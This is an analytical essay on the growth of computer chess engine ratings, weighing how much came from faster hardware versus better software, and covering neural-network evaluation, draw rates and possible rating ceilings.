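As errors become rarer, a smaller share of them decide the game. Fritz's deeper copy lost about 11% of its games at almost every depth, while draws gradually replaced its wins. The pattern is even clearer in Houdini's last four matches. The faster copy won about four fifths of the decisive games in each, but the share of draws rose from 57% to 67%, which cut the gain from 93 points to 68.

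Extra speed also doesn't fix some faults. One programmer in Osterlund's thread described the engine Jonny at the 2011 world championship, where it ran on more than 800 processor cores and searched at least 15 plies deeper than on a PC. At 70 points per doubling, the extra speed should have added about 630 points. Jonny still lost a game by castling to the wrong side, a mistake the programmer had fixed in another engine years earlier by changing its evaluation. The real gain would have been smaller than 630 points, because hundreds of cores never give hundreds of times the useful speed, but a program that misjudges a type of position will often misjudge it at greater depth too.

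Finally, developers tune a program at the speeds they test. Hippke notes that Stockfish's developers rely on thousands of very fast games, at a few million nodes per move, while the best-known competitions use longer ones. The developers therefore have a reason to make the program play well across this range, but not at 10,000 nodes per move. If a program plays badly at low speeds because nobody tuned it for them, its rating will rise sharply with the first increases in speed. The steep part of these curves may therefore be due as much to this lack of tuning as to the nature of chess.

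### Self-play and other opponents

In all these ladders, as in Belle's matches, a program plays against itself, so the results may overstate the gain against other programs. Nerici guessed that the gain against people would be even smaller.

The programmer who described Jonny had seen a version of the engine Diep that skipped unpromising moves near the end of the search. It searched two plies deeper and beat the version that didn't skip them, but did significantly worse against other engines.

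Osterlund's 14,976 games can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Stockfish, Crafty and Osterlund's own engine, Texel, each played at three speeds, and every version played every other. The gain from doubling the speed can be measured by matching two versions of the same program directly, or by comparing how well they did against the other two programs.

| Program and doubling | Gain in direct match | Average gain against the other programs |
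|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, first | 178 | 171 |
| Stockfish, second | 134 | 146 |
| Crafty, first | 174 | 123 |
| Crafty, second | 114 | 108 |
| Texel, first | 196 | 153 |
| Texel, second | 162 | 142 |
| Average | 160 | 140 |

Self-play exaggerated the gain by about 20 points, or one seventh. Each direct match has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the excess is only a little larger than chance might produce, and for Stockfish's second doubling self-play understated the gain. If self-play also exaggerated gains by the same proportion at slower speeds, Houdini's 68 points would be nearer 60. This would not explain the bend unless the exaggeration was much greater at low speeds than at high ones.

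### A straight line made of bending curves

Ratings rose in a straight line even though each program gains less as machines get faster, because people kept switching to new programs. Suppose that speed doubles every two years and that every program gains 80 points from its first doubling, then 60, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5. Every six years a new program appears that is 90 points stronger than the old one on the machines of the day, and it starts the same series of gains from the beginning.

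| Year | Speed | Program A | Program B | Program C | Line rising 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **2000** | | | 2000 |
| 2 | 2 | **2080** | | | 2090 |
| 4 | 4 | **2140** | | | 2180 |
| 6 | 8 | 2180 | **2270** | | 2270 |
| 8 | 16 | 2210 | **2350** | | 2360 |
| 10 | 32 | 2230 | **2410** | | 2450 |
| 12 | 64 | 2245 | 2450 | **2540** | 2540 |
| 14 | 128 | 2255 | 2480 | **2620** | 2630 |
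| 16 | 256 | 2260 | 2500 | **2680** | 2720 |

The best program of each year, in bold, is always within 40 points of the straight line, closer than the real SSDF leaders were to theirs. Program A has almost stopped improving by the end, and the best rating stays near the line only because new programs take over in time. Without program B, the best rating in year 10 would be 220 points below the line.

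Tests of Fritz, Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish show that each program gains less from extra speed as it gets faster. Whether a better program avoids this decline has been only partly measured. The Stockfish developers played versions 7 to 15 against one another at a fixed speed and also with 20% time odds. Version 11 was 231 points stronger than version 7, yet the time odds were worth 41 points to version 11 and 38 to version 7. By contrast, when Houdini 3 gained 249 points purely by going from 256,000 nodes to 1 million, the value of the next doubling fell from 134 points to 93. Up to version 11, then, better programming had raised Stockfish's rating without reducing its gain from extra time, but by version 15 the time odds were worth only about 25 points.

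A comparison of Stockfish 14 and 17 also shows that the older program's gains from extra time shrink sooner. In ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to match it. In one-minute games, it was still 46 points behind with eight times as long, and the developers estimated that it would need sixteen times as long to draw level.

For the decades before that, the fresh start is an inference from scattered figures. Mephisto Portorose gained about 70 points per doubling on the home computers of 1990. More than twenty years later, Houdini 3 was some 1,000 points stronger and still gained an estimated 55 per doubling at CCRL's slower time limit. Kaufman drew the same conclusion from the old rule of thumb, which still held at serious time limits but at far greater depths than in 1991, so "the curve has been shifted substantially."

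A plausible reason for the shift is that programmers write for the machines they have, as Bo Persson pointed out in Peteshnick's thread *ELO "inflation" due to hardware improvements*. A program of the 1980s left out chess knowledge that took too long to compute. On a faster machine it would use the extra speed to search more positions, even though a better evaluation would have helped it more. Later programmers had enough computing power to include the better evaluation and built their programs around it.

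In the numerical example, the best rating rises by 680 points in sixteen years. The two changes of program add 90 points each on the day they happen. Faster machines alone would have added 260 points to program A's rating, not the full 500 that remain. The other 240 required both the speed and a program able to use it, and how to divide them between hardware and software depends on which programs one runs on which machines.

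## 2013 to 2022: dividing the gain between faster machines and better programs

Several people have estimated hardware's share of the rise as a single percentage, and their estimates range from about 25% to 90%. They differ partly in how they treated the gain that needed both a faster machine and a better program, and partly because of arithmetic mistakes.

### Exponential inputs, linear output

In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten called the line in a chart of chess ratings "remarkably linear". He saw it as an example of sharply diminishing returns to computing power.

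The post discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine cleverer than people designs a still cleverer one, and so on. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so over time T it would rise roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line.

That result depends on using the Elo scale, which Felten calls the natural measure of chess skill. If the measure is instead the odds of winning, and a doubling of speed adds 70 points, the same reasoning gives growth of about T^2.4. This is much faster than linear growth but still not an explosion. At 120 points per doubling, the growth would be exponential.

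Felten also counted two exponential inputs, computing capacity and the performance of algorithms. The post therefore doesn't credit hardware with the whole rise.

### A regression on 31 programs

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, make the strongest statistical case for hardware. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's Ken Thompson.) They collected programs from 1957 to 2019, using results against people up to 2006 and world computer championships after that. For 31 of them they had both a rating and a speed in positions per second, and the best-fitting line was

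rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in speed account for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, and computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. Multiplying 242 by 0.14 gives 34, so computing power would account for 34 of the 37.6 points, or 90%.

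The calculation goes wrong if programs improved while machines got faster, because the fitted slope then absorbs both. An extreme case shows how badly. Suppose that computing power had no effect at all, and that programmers raised ratings by exactly 37.6 points every year. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, the calendar year accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. A regression of ratings on computing power would then find a slope of

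37.6 × 0.88 / 0.14 ≈ 236 points per tenfold increase

with an R² of 0.88. The published figures are 242 and 0.88. The match is closer than it should be, since the growth in speed comes from 43 programs and the slope from 31. But a world where hardware did nearly everything and one where it did nothing would produce almost the same regression, so the 90% can't be read as hardware's share.

Individual machines also lie far from the line. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would be rated about 3090 if it were on the line, some 240 points above Regan's estimate from its moves. Stockfish 13, which Thompson and colleagues list at 3547, would have to search about 16 billion positions a second to be on it. A fast desktop computer of 2021 searched 78 million, fewer than half as many as Deep Blue, and Stockfish reached its rating with less computing than that, so positions per second can't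 explain its 700-point lead over Deep Blue.

Positions per second is an awkward measure of hardware because it also depends on the program. Faster code raises it on the same computer, and studying each position more carefully lowers it.

### The reply from experiments

Thompson and colleagues know that two rising trends will correlate even if neither causes the other. Their main defence is that people in each field have tested the effect of computing power directly. The US weather agency, for example, gives a one-hour forecast two hours of computing to see whether it improves. They add that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster systems, which would make little sense if speed didn't help.

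Chess has better experiments of this kind, from Belle to Houdini, than most fields, and they clearly show that extra speed makes a program stronger. Over part of the range, their results are compatible with a gain of 73 points per doubling of speed. But they measure the gain for a single program, and that gain shrinks as the program gets faster. So they can't establish that hardware alone would have kept ratings rising by 34 points a year for six decades.

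The argument from spending is weaker for chess than for the other fields. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess systems peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, though ratings kept rising. They acknowledge that designers may have been less careful since then to prove that extra computing was worthwhile.

The statistical appendix to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* removes the shared trend by relating changes in rating to changes in computing power, instead of comparing their levels. For chess, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in computing power falls from 242 to 93 points, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. Computing power grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, so 93 points per tenfold increase comes to 13 points a year, about a third of the total gain. The 95% range runs from slightly below zero to 28 points a year, which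 is too wide to establish much about computing power's share.

The test picks up only immediate effects, so it would give a low figure if programmers need time to exploit new machines, as the paper itself notes. The paper's conclusion also describes the contribution of computing power as including "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it." On this reading, the 90% covers hardware plus whatever software improvement went with it, which makes the figure much easier to accept.

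### Crafty, 1995 to 2010

Hyatt also credited hardware with most of the gain, based on tests of Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version, according to the summary in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014).

To estimate the gain from hardware, Hyatt slowed the old version down. In *Final results*, halving its speed lowered its rating by 76 points, and halving it again lowered it by another 88. Hyatt rounded this to 80 points per doubling and multiplied by ten doublings, a thousandfold speed-up since 1995, to get 800 points. By this estimate, hardware contributed roughly twice as much as software.

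Hyatt measured only two of the ten doublings. The total of 1,160 points is also too large, since the leader of the SSDF list gained 921 points over the same years. Hyatt didn't trust either number much but expected the ratio to hold.

The ratio describes Crafty, which was over 300 points weaker than Rybka 4 in 2010. If those 300 points also count as software progress, the split becomes 800 to 660, close to even. This assumes that Crafty was among the best programs in 1995.

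### Software's share from the rating lists

Grace studied six fields, including chess, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total. Grace warns that people tend to report on fields where algorithms improved quickly, which would make this range too high.

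For chess, Grace judged the evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of the rise. Hardware's estimated share varies widely with the number of rating points assumed for each doubling of speed. With ratings rising 50 points a year and speed doubling every two years, hardware accounts for 35% of the rise at 35 points per doubling, 70% at 70 points and all of it at 100. People have proposed all three values. The remainder is attributed to software.

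Another approach is to put the best programs of different years on one rating list, as if they had all run on the same machine. In the forum post *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, Fierz did this for 1997 to 2015. The best program's rating rose from 2524 to 3267, a gain of 743 points from software alone, or 41 a year.

To get this result, Fierz had to join CCRL's ratings to SSDF ratings from three different machines. A single engine, Rybka 1.2, links the two lists. One program links the 1997 machine to the second, where it gained 57 points, and two programs link the second machine to the third, where they gained 50 and 75 points.

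Joost Buijs objected in the same thread that about 119 points was far too little for a speed-up of more than six times. At 70 points per doubling, the speed-up should add about 180 points, which would reduce the software gain to around 680. Buijs also pointed out that Hiarcs 6, a stronger program than the one Fierz chose for 1997, was rated 2587 in May of that year. But that rating dates from before SSDF lowered its ratings by 100 points in 2000. In the later series Hiarcs 6 is rated 2418, and after Fierz's corrections it is within ten points of the program he used.

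Another tester noted that CCRL had lowered its own list by about 100 points around 2012, which could mean Fierz's figure is too low. Fierz allowed for an error of 100 points either way, which seems about right. Buijs put the maximum at around 450 but gave no calculation.

The same overlaps give a rough estimate of the gain from hardware. Programs gained about 119 points between SSDF's 1997 machine and the Athlon it introduced in 2001, and an average of 142 more on its four-core machine of 2008. The total of 261 points is 28% of the 916 points by which SSDF's top rating rose from 1997 to 2015. SSDF was still using its 2008 machine in 2015, so someone who bought a new computer every year would have gained more from hardware.

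### Old programs on new machines

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tried to measure the split in 2021 by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Among desktop processors costing under $1,000, the 2021 model ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as the 2013 one. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. The full gap is 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish developers' own tests, in which the program plays against itself. Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

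That division is wrong because both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware. They measure only the gain from software, so the 189 points from hardware must be added to each. Total progress was 189 + 379 = 568 points by CCRL's figure, or 820 by the developers', and hardware's share was 33% or 23%, respectively. The games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less, though Hippke expected the result to hold for longer ones.

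For a longer span, Hippke used Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. Rebel and Stockfish 13 played 1,911 games on the same modern processor. Rebel drew 18, all as White, and lost the rest, which puts it 941 points behind, give or take 63. Hippke subtracted this from Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3630 to get 2689 for Rebel on a modern machine.

On a 90 MHz Pentium, Rebel had an SSDF rating of 2415. It gained 274 points on a faster machine, which Hippke estimated had about 200 times as much computing power. That gain is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13, which leaves 77% for software.

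The 941 points come directly from the games, but the 274 points are the difference between ratings on two separate lists. SSDF published the 2415 rating in December 1996, before it cut its ratings by 100 points. Adjusting for that cut raises the gain to 374 points, or 28% of a larger total. If CCRL's later reduction also applies, the gain is 474 points, or 33%.

The figure of 200 is doubtful too. It is based on Rebel examining 90,000 positions per move in the 1990s, which is only 500 a second at SSDF's three minutes a move. According to the benchmarks in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8, a much later program, examines 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, or 1.1 million per move. If Rebel was at least that fast, the 17.5 million positions per move in Hippke's test were at most about 16 times as many as it examined in the 1990s.

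The real increase may have been even smaller. The test allowed about two seconds a move, enough for some 3 million positions at the processor's speed of 1.5 million a second. Rebel ran on a far faster machine but had far less time per move. Its gain of 274 to 474 points therefore seems to come from perhaps two to four doublings, and it understates what 25 years of hardware improvements could have added at tournament speed.

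Hippke argued from the two experiments that hardware's share of the gain falls over longer periods, from about half over ten years to 22% over 25, because each program gains less and less from extra speed. Returns from speed do diminish, but most of the difference arises because one figure divides hardware's gain by the software gap and the other divides it by the total gain. When both use the total, the ranges are the same.

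| Comparison | Years | Points from hardware | Points from software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression by Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 34 a year | 4 a year | 90% |
| Crafty | 1995–2010 | 800 | 360 | 69% |
| Same programs on successive SSDF machines | 1997–2015 | 261 | 655 | 28% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 1996–2021 | 274–474 | 941 | 23–33% |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 189 | 379–631 | 23–33% |

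### New programs on old machines

For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 to the speed of older home computers. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common machine in 1997, its rating was still about 3000. At the speed of a 100 MHz machine from 1994, it fell to 2850, Kasparov's level. With a program as good as Stockfish 8, a home computer could therefore have matched the world champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did.

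Hippke repeated the test in 2021 with measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings. In this version, which Hippke thought more realistic, Stockfish 8 needed a 1997 machine to reach Kasparov's level. But the result depends heavily on thinking time. At three minutes a move, the 75 MHz Pentium searches 1.1 million positions, and by Hippke's own results Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3200. Houdini's gains over the same doublings are larger and better measured, and using them gives about 2980. The original 3000 is therefore a fair middle value, though it could easily be off by 150 points.

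Hippke also left the memory at a modern size, which favours Stockfish. But nobody rewrote Stockfish for a 1990s processor, which might have made it several times faster.

A match between real machines supports the same conclusion. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, responded to a claim by two strong players, one a grandmaster, that engines owed all their recent progress to faster computers. Silver ran Komodo 8, the top engine of 2014, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search 20 plies deep.

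Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to measure the gap, which Silver put at 280 points, but an unbeaten score would be unlikely if the two sides had been equal. Even a tied match would have meant that eight years of better programming helped as much as a 50-fold speed-up, or 5.6 doublings. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months doubles about 5.3 times in eight years. By this measure, software contributed at least as much as hardware between 2006 and 2014.

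### Which change comes first

Hippke proposed testing an old and a new program, each on both an old and a new machine. Nobody has published a clean version of this test, but the figures above allow a rough one for 1997 and 2015.

| | SSDF's machine of 1997 | SSDF's machine of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Best program of 1997 | 2418 | about 2680 |
| Best program of 2015 or 2016 | about 3000 | 3334 |

The total gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is 916 points. There are two ways to get there:

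- Change the machine first. Hardware adds 261 points (28%), and the new program then adds 655 (72%).
- Change the program first. Software adds 582 points (64%), and the new machine then adds 334 (36%).

The gain can be divided correctly by counting either change first. The new machine adds 261 points to the old program's rating and 334 to the new program's. The 73-point difference appears only when both changes are made, so it is credited to whichever change is counted second.

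This joint gain is poorly known because it depends on Stockfish 8's rating on the 1997 machine, the least certain number in the table. If that rating is 2850, the joint gain is 223 points, and hardware's share is 28% or 53%, depending on whether the hardware or the program is changed first. If it is 3200, the joint gain is negative, meaning that the new program gained less from the faster machine than the old one did. That seems unlikely, since the 3200 estimate relies on the part of Hippke's curve that is probably too flat.

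The order of the upgrades can't explain all the disagreement. The Crafty and Rebel experiments both ran the old program on the new machine first, yet hardware's share was 69% in one and 23% to 33% in the other. The main reason is that Hyatt credited hardware with ten doublings at a constant 80 points each, while Rebel probably got no more than four. The regression credits hardware with more than either order would, because it counts both the joint gain and any software progress that happened to keep pace with hardware.

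### Programs written for bigger computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a reason for the joint gain and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments to test it. He divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third part resembles Bo Persson's point that programmers write for the machines they have.

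Christiano's test needs two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original machine, and the tester finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern machine, and the tester finds how much computing power the old program needs to catch up. For example, the new program might win with 1% of the old machine's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the modern machine's power. The first figure would measure improvement at the old program's own task, and the second would also include the adaptation.

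Hippke's results for Stockfish 3 and 13 give an approximate comparison in both directions. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computing, although this figure rests on only ten games. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. These figures are nearly equal, so they show no sign of adaptation. But both matches took place at modern speeds, and the two versions are only eight years apart.

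The longer comparison, between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, gives a different result. On a modern machine, Rebel roughly matched Stockfish when it searched 800 times as many positions per move. To catch Stockfish at full speed, Rebel would have to gain 941 rating points. Even at a constant 70 points per doubling, that would take more than 13 doublings, or a speed-up of about 11,000 times. It would take far more if Rebel's gains shrank as other programs' have. The jump from 800 to at least 11,000 is the pattern Christiano described, but the second number is an extrapolation, and even the first match gave Rebel far more computing power than it was designed for.

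Newer engines are adapted to multiple processors and larger memories. Before about 1996, most engines could use only one processor or made poor use of several, so a modern desktop's extra cores would do little or nothing for them. Hippke's match gave each side a single core, so its result leaves out this advantage of newer engines. Older engines also had to fit their tables of stored positions into much less memory. Christiano suspected that memory mattered, but Hippke thought it added only a few points to Stockfish's rating.

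Faster machines also helped produce the better programs. The Stockfish developers test their changes in thousands of games, which would have taken a 1990s programmer far too long. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure, any chess knowledge that came from large amounts of computing, such as tables of solved endgames, because counting it as software would overstate what human research had achieved. None of the experiments fully does this. When developers add an improvement found through such testing to Stockfish, every comparison on equal hardware attributes the whole gain to software, even though faster machines helped find it.

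## 2017 to 2026: neural networks, draws and the top of the scale

Until 2020, Stockfish's developers wrote its evaluation function by hand and tuned the weights in large numbers of test games. Neural networks then replaced the handwritten function. At about the same time, draws became so common among the best programs that ratings became harder to interpret.

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess, had learned to beat Stockfish 8 by playing against itself. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. It judged positions with a large neural network, a function with millions of numbers set automatically during training. The network was slow, so AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but it judged each one much better. The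 two programs ran on very different hardware, and critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, so the 100-point lead is only a rough estimate. Volunteers soon built Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that works on the same principles and runs on graphics cards.

Hand-written evaluation still had some room to improve. According to the Stockfish blog, version 11, released in January 2020, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero.

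On August 6, 2020, the Stockfish developers added a neural network of their own, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). Its input is a long list of yes-or-no facts about where the pieces stand. A move changes only a few of these facts, so the engine can adjust the previous totals instead of recalculating them all. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor and for the alpha-beta search that Stockfish already used. The developers report that version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, more than twice as many as Deep Blue.

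Developers train this small network on positions that a slower, more accurate evaluator has already scored. For version 18, they could use over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0. For version 19, according to the Stockfish announcement, they had hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Lc0 network. This training transfers much of the slow network's knowledge to the fast one, so this too is a software gain that required a great deal of computing.

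### The step from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version with a neural network. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same type of processor at three time limits, so its ratings clearly show how much stronger Stockfish 12 was than the version before it.

| Time per game, plus time per move | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 12 | Gain |
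|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds + 0.08 | 3158 | 3326 | 168 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 | 3383 | 3488 | 105 |
| 144 seconds + 1.12 | 3440 | 3530 | 90 |

The gain nearly halves when the programs have more time. A deeper search can find some of what a better evaluation detects immediately, and slower games contain fewer mistakes for the better program to exploit.

Between Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 11, the index rose by 39, 32 and 41 points a year at the three time limits. Stockfish 12 came seven and a half months later, and its gain beyond the growth expected in that time equaled 3.7, 2.6 and 1.6 years of earlier progress. At short time limits, this jump is close to the four-year discontinuity that AI Impacts found for 2008, but at the longest limit it is less than half as large.

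The gain from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 is much smaller at slow tournament time controls. Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, rates them 3529 and 3547. The 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 43 points either way, so it could be zero, and even the top of the range is well below the 90 points on the index. Both versions are hard to beat when they have that much time, all eight cores of the test machine and their own prepared openings.

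### Growth since 2020

The index can also be used to check whether progress has slowed, since its machine, time limits and openings stay the same.

| Versions | Period | Points a year, 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| 12 to 18 | Sep 2020 – Jan 2026 | 42 | 26 | 25 |
| *of which* 12 to 14.1 | Sep 2020 – Oct 2021 | 106 | 79 | 66 |
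| *of which* 14.1 to 18 | Oct 2021 – Jan 2026 | 25 | 11 | 14 |

Between versions 12 and 18, Stockfish gained an average of about 42 points a year in the shortest games and about 25 in the longer ones. It improved rapidly in the first year or so, while the developers were still working out how to use the network, and then much more slowly for more than four years.

The exact rates depend on where one splits the period. Starting the slow phase at version 14 gives 31, 16 and 22 points a year, and starting it at version 15 gives 24, 6 and 17. Single entries are also noisy; in 60-second games, Stockfish 15 is rated nine points above the later 15.1. But all these rates are lower than the rate for the same time limit before 2020.

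Nearly all of this growth comes from software, while the slope of the SSDF list also reflects faster test machines, so the two aren't comparable. It is fairer to compare the growth with Fierz's estimate that software alone added 41 points a year between 1997 and 2015. Growth since 2020 matches that estimate in 8-second games but falls well short of it in the longer games, which are closer to the conditions behind the estimate.

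### Draws, and openings that avoid them

Programs at the top of the lists now draw most of their games. On CCRL's May 2026 blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors ranks first at 3792. It scored 62.2% in 3,086 games and drew 74.8% of them, so it won about 25% and lost about 0.4%. That is about sixty wins for every loss, but the score corresponds to a lead of only about 85 rating points over its opponents. Without draws, the same ratio of wins to losses would correspond to a lead of about 710 points. Reckless 0.9.0, another leading engine, drew 90% of its games.

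To tell two such engines apart, a tester needs either a huge number of games or starting positions that are harder to draw. For a tournament of top engines, Banks (2023), in *The Elite 2023-2*, chose an opening book that should produce roughly 70% draws. Stefan Pohl, who tests new versions of Stockfish, goes further and starts every game from an opening that gives White a large advantage, near the border between a draw and a loss for Black. The Stockfish developers used the same openings in their own tests for a time.

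The effect on the results is drastic. In the 39,000 games that Pohl (2026) had on file on December 5, White won 36.5%, 63.4% were draws, and Black won 41 games, or about 0.1%. On CCRL's blitz list, Black won 22.4% of all games.

To keep such openings fair, the engines play each one twice, swapping colours, and testers often count the two games as one result, called a game pair. If White wins both games, the pair is tied. An engine wins the pair if it wins with White and draws with Black.

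Pohl's match between Stockfish 18 and 19 can illustrate the difference this makes. Stockfish 19 won about 650 of the 3,000 games and lost about 400, nearly all of them by whichever side had White. The developers announced that version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses. If the ratio was exactly three in Pohl's match, the 1,500 pairs would break down roughly as follows:

- Stockfish 19 won 375 pairs and Stockfish 18 won 125.
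- White won both games in 275 pairs.
- Both games were drawn in 725 pairs.

Stockfish 19 won 1.6 times as many individual games as it lost. The ratio rises to 3 for pairs of games, because pairing cancels the 550 games that White won regardless of which engine was playing. Pairs make a small improvement easier to detect, but winning three times as many pairs as it lost sounds like a much bigger advance than the 30 rating points Pohl measured.

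The developers put the gain from version 18 to 19 at up to 44 points. They had announced up to 46 points for version 18 over 17, but Pohl found 29, and the index has 31, 10 and 27 at its three time limits. Adding up the announced maximums for successive versions would therefore overstate progress.

The choice of openings also affects ratings over longer periods. From Stockfish 16 to 18, the gain was 64 points in Pohl's tests but only 38, 20 and 44 on the index. Pohl's games are much slower, at 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, which would normally make the gain smaller. His unbalanced openings probably explain why it was larger. They test how well an engine wins a promising position or saves a bad one, and engines that nearly always draw from a level start still differ noticeably in those skills.

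### A ceiling set by draws

If a weaker program can nearly always draw, there may be a limit to how far above it any opponent can be rated. Regan turns this into an argument for a hard ceiling on chess ratings:

1. Suppose that a program with rating R can draw at least a fraction d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one.
2. Those draws alone give the program an expected score of at least d/2.
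3. Find the rating gap x at which the formula gives the weaker side exactly d/2. It is x = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).
4. No opponent can earn a rating above R + x from games against this program.

| Share of games the program can always draw (d) | Its minimum score | Highest possible lead over it (x) | Years to gain that lead at 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 512 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 191 | 4 |
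| 0.9 | 45% | 35 | less than 1 |

Ratings can't keep rising in a straight line forever against an opponent that can always draw a fixed share of its games. A straight line would require the ratio of points won to points lost to grow by the same factor every year, but that ratio can never exceed 3 against an opponent that can always draw half its games, or 1.22 against one that can always draw 90%.

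Regan adds a condition to the first step. A program that always plays the same move in the same position has weaknesses that an opponent could look up in advance and then use to win the same game repeatedly. The program may have to choose slightly inferior moves at random to prevent this.

The ceiling also applies only to games against that one program. A rating list combines results against many opponents, so a new program could rise above R + x by scoring higher against weaker programs than the formula predicts.

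Finding d is the hard part, because nobody has a perfect opponent to test against. The draw rates on CCRL's list don't determine it, since they come from games against existing engines, most of them weaker than the leader.

An old program's results against a new one at least give an upper limit on d. In Sandin's report, Stockfish 16 beat Stockfish 8, released nearly seven years earlier, by 28 points to 12. If Stockfish 8 won none of the 40 games, it drew 60% of them. The best possible opponent would do at least as well as Stockfish 16, so d for Stockfish 8 is probably no higher than about 0.6, and its ceiling is at least 147 points above it. The same two versions are 312 points apart on the index, in games of a few minutes. The ceiling therefore depends on thinking time and is lower in slow games.

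Regan thought the ceiling might be near for chess but higher for Go, where games last longer and a tiny difference separates a win from a loss. The argument doesn't establish how near the chess ceiling is. If today's best engines could draw 90% of their games against perfect play from the normal starting position, less than a year of progress at the old rate would remain, compared with about four years if they could draw only half.

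Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no person or program will ever be rated above about 4000. He assumes that chess is a draw with best play, that a strong enough program can always avoid losing, and that a program becomes strong enough at around 4000.

Regan says nearly everyone believes the first assumption, though researchers have proved it only for checkers and not for chess. The second is true of a perfect player by definition, and it is plausible for imperfect programs because the leading engines very rarely lose. Friedel gives no calculation for the third. The article includes a curve that levels off at 4000, but ChatGPT drew it that way because Friedel had asked for a plateau there.

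One of Friedel's readers described a more systematic estimate of the limit, which they had made around 2010. They measured how the share of draws between computers grew with longer time limits and higher ratings, and extended the trend to reach a limit of about 3800, which now seemed slightly too high to them. Another reader pointed out that the argument covers only the normal starting position. In Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 arrangements, White might be able to force a win from some of them.

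Whether any program has passed 4000 depends on the list. In Banks's September 2026 report, 16 programs are rated above 4000 on CCRL's Fischer Random list, including Reckless at 4101. These ratings don't refute Friedel, who was writing about ordinary chess and a scale tied to human ratings, but no current list measures ratings that high on that scale.

### One program with ratings from 3550 to 4100

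Stockfish 18 appears on most of the active lists, at very different levels.

| List | Conditions | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 8 seconds + 0.08 | 3553 |
| CEGT | 10 minutes + 5 seconds, one processor | 3612 |
| Computer Chess Index | 144 seconds + 1.12 | 3665 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | Shuffled starting positions | 3829 |
| Pohl | 30 minutes + 5 seconds, openings that favour White | 3875 |
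| CCRL, Fischer Random | Shuffled starting positions | 4093 |

The *CEGT* figure dates from February 2026. Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* puts the Fischer Random rating even higher in March, at 4103. The lowest and highest figures are 550 points apart. They can't be on the same scale, because a gap that large would mean Stockfish 18 should score 96% against itself.

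Each list has its own zero point, which accounts for most of this disagreement. The gaps between programs are far more consistent. Stockfish 18's ratings on CCRL's two lists for shuffled positions differ by 264 points. Fifteen other programs appear in the same version on both lists, and for fourteen of them the gap to Stockfish differs by at most 22 points between the lists. The exception is Halogen 16, which is 198 points behind Stockfish on one list and 121 on the other.

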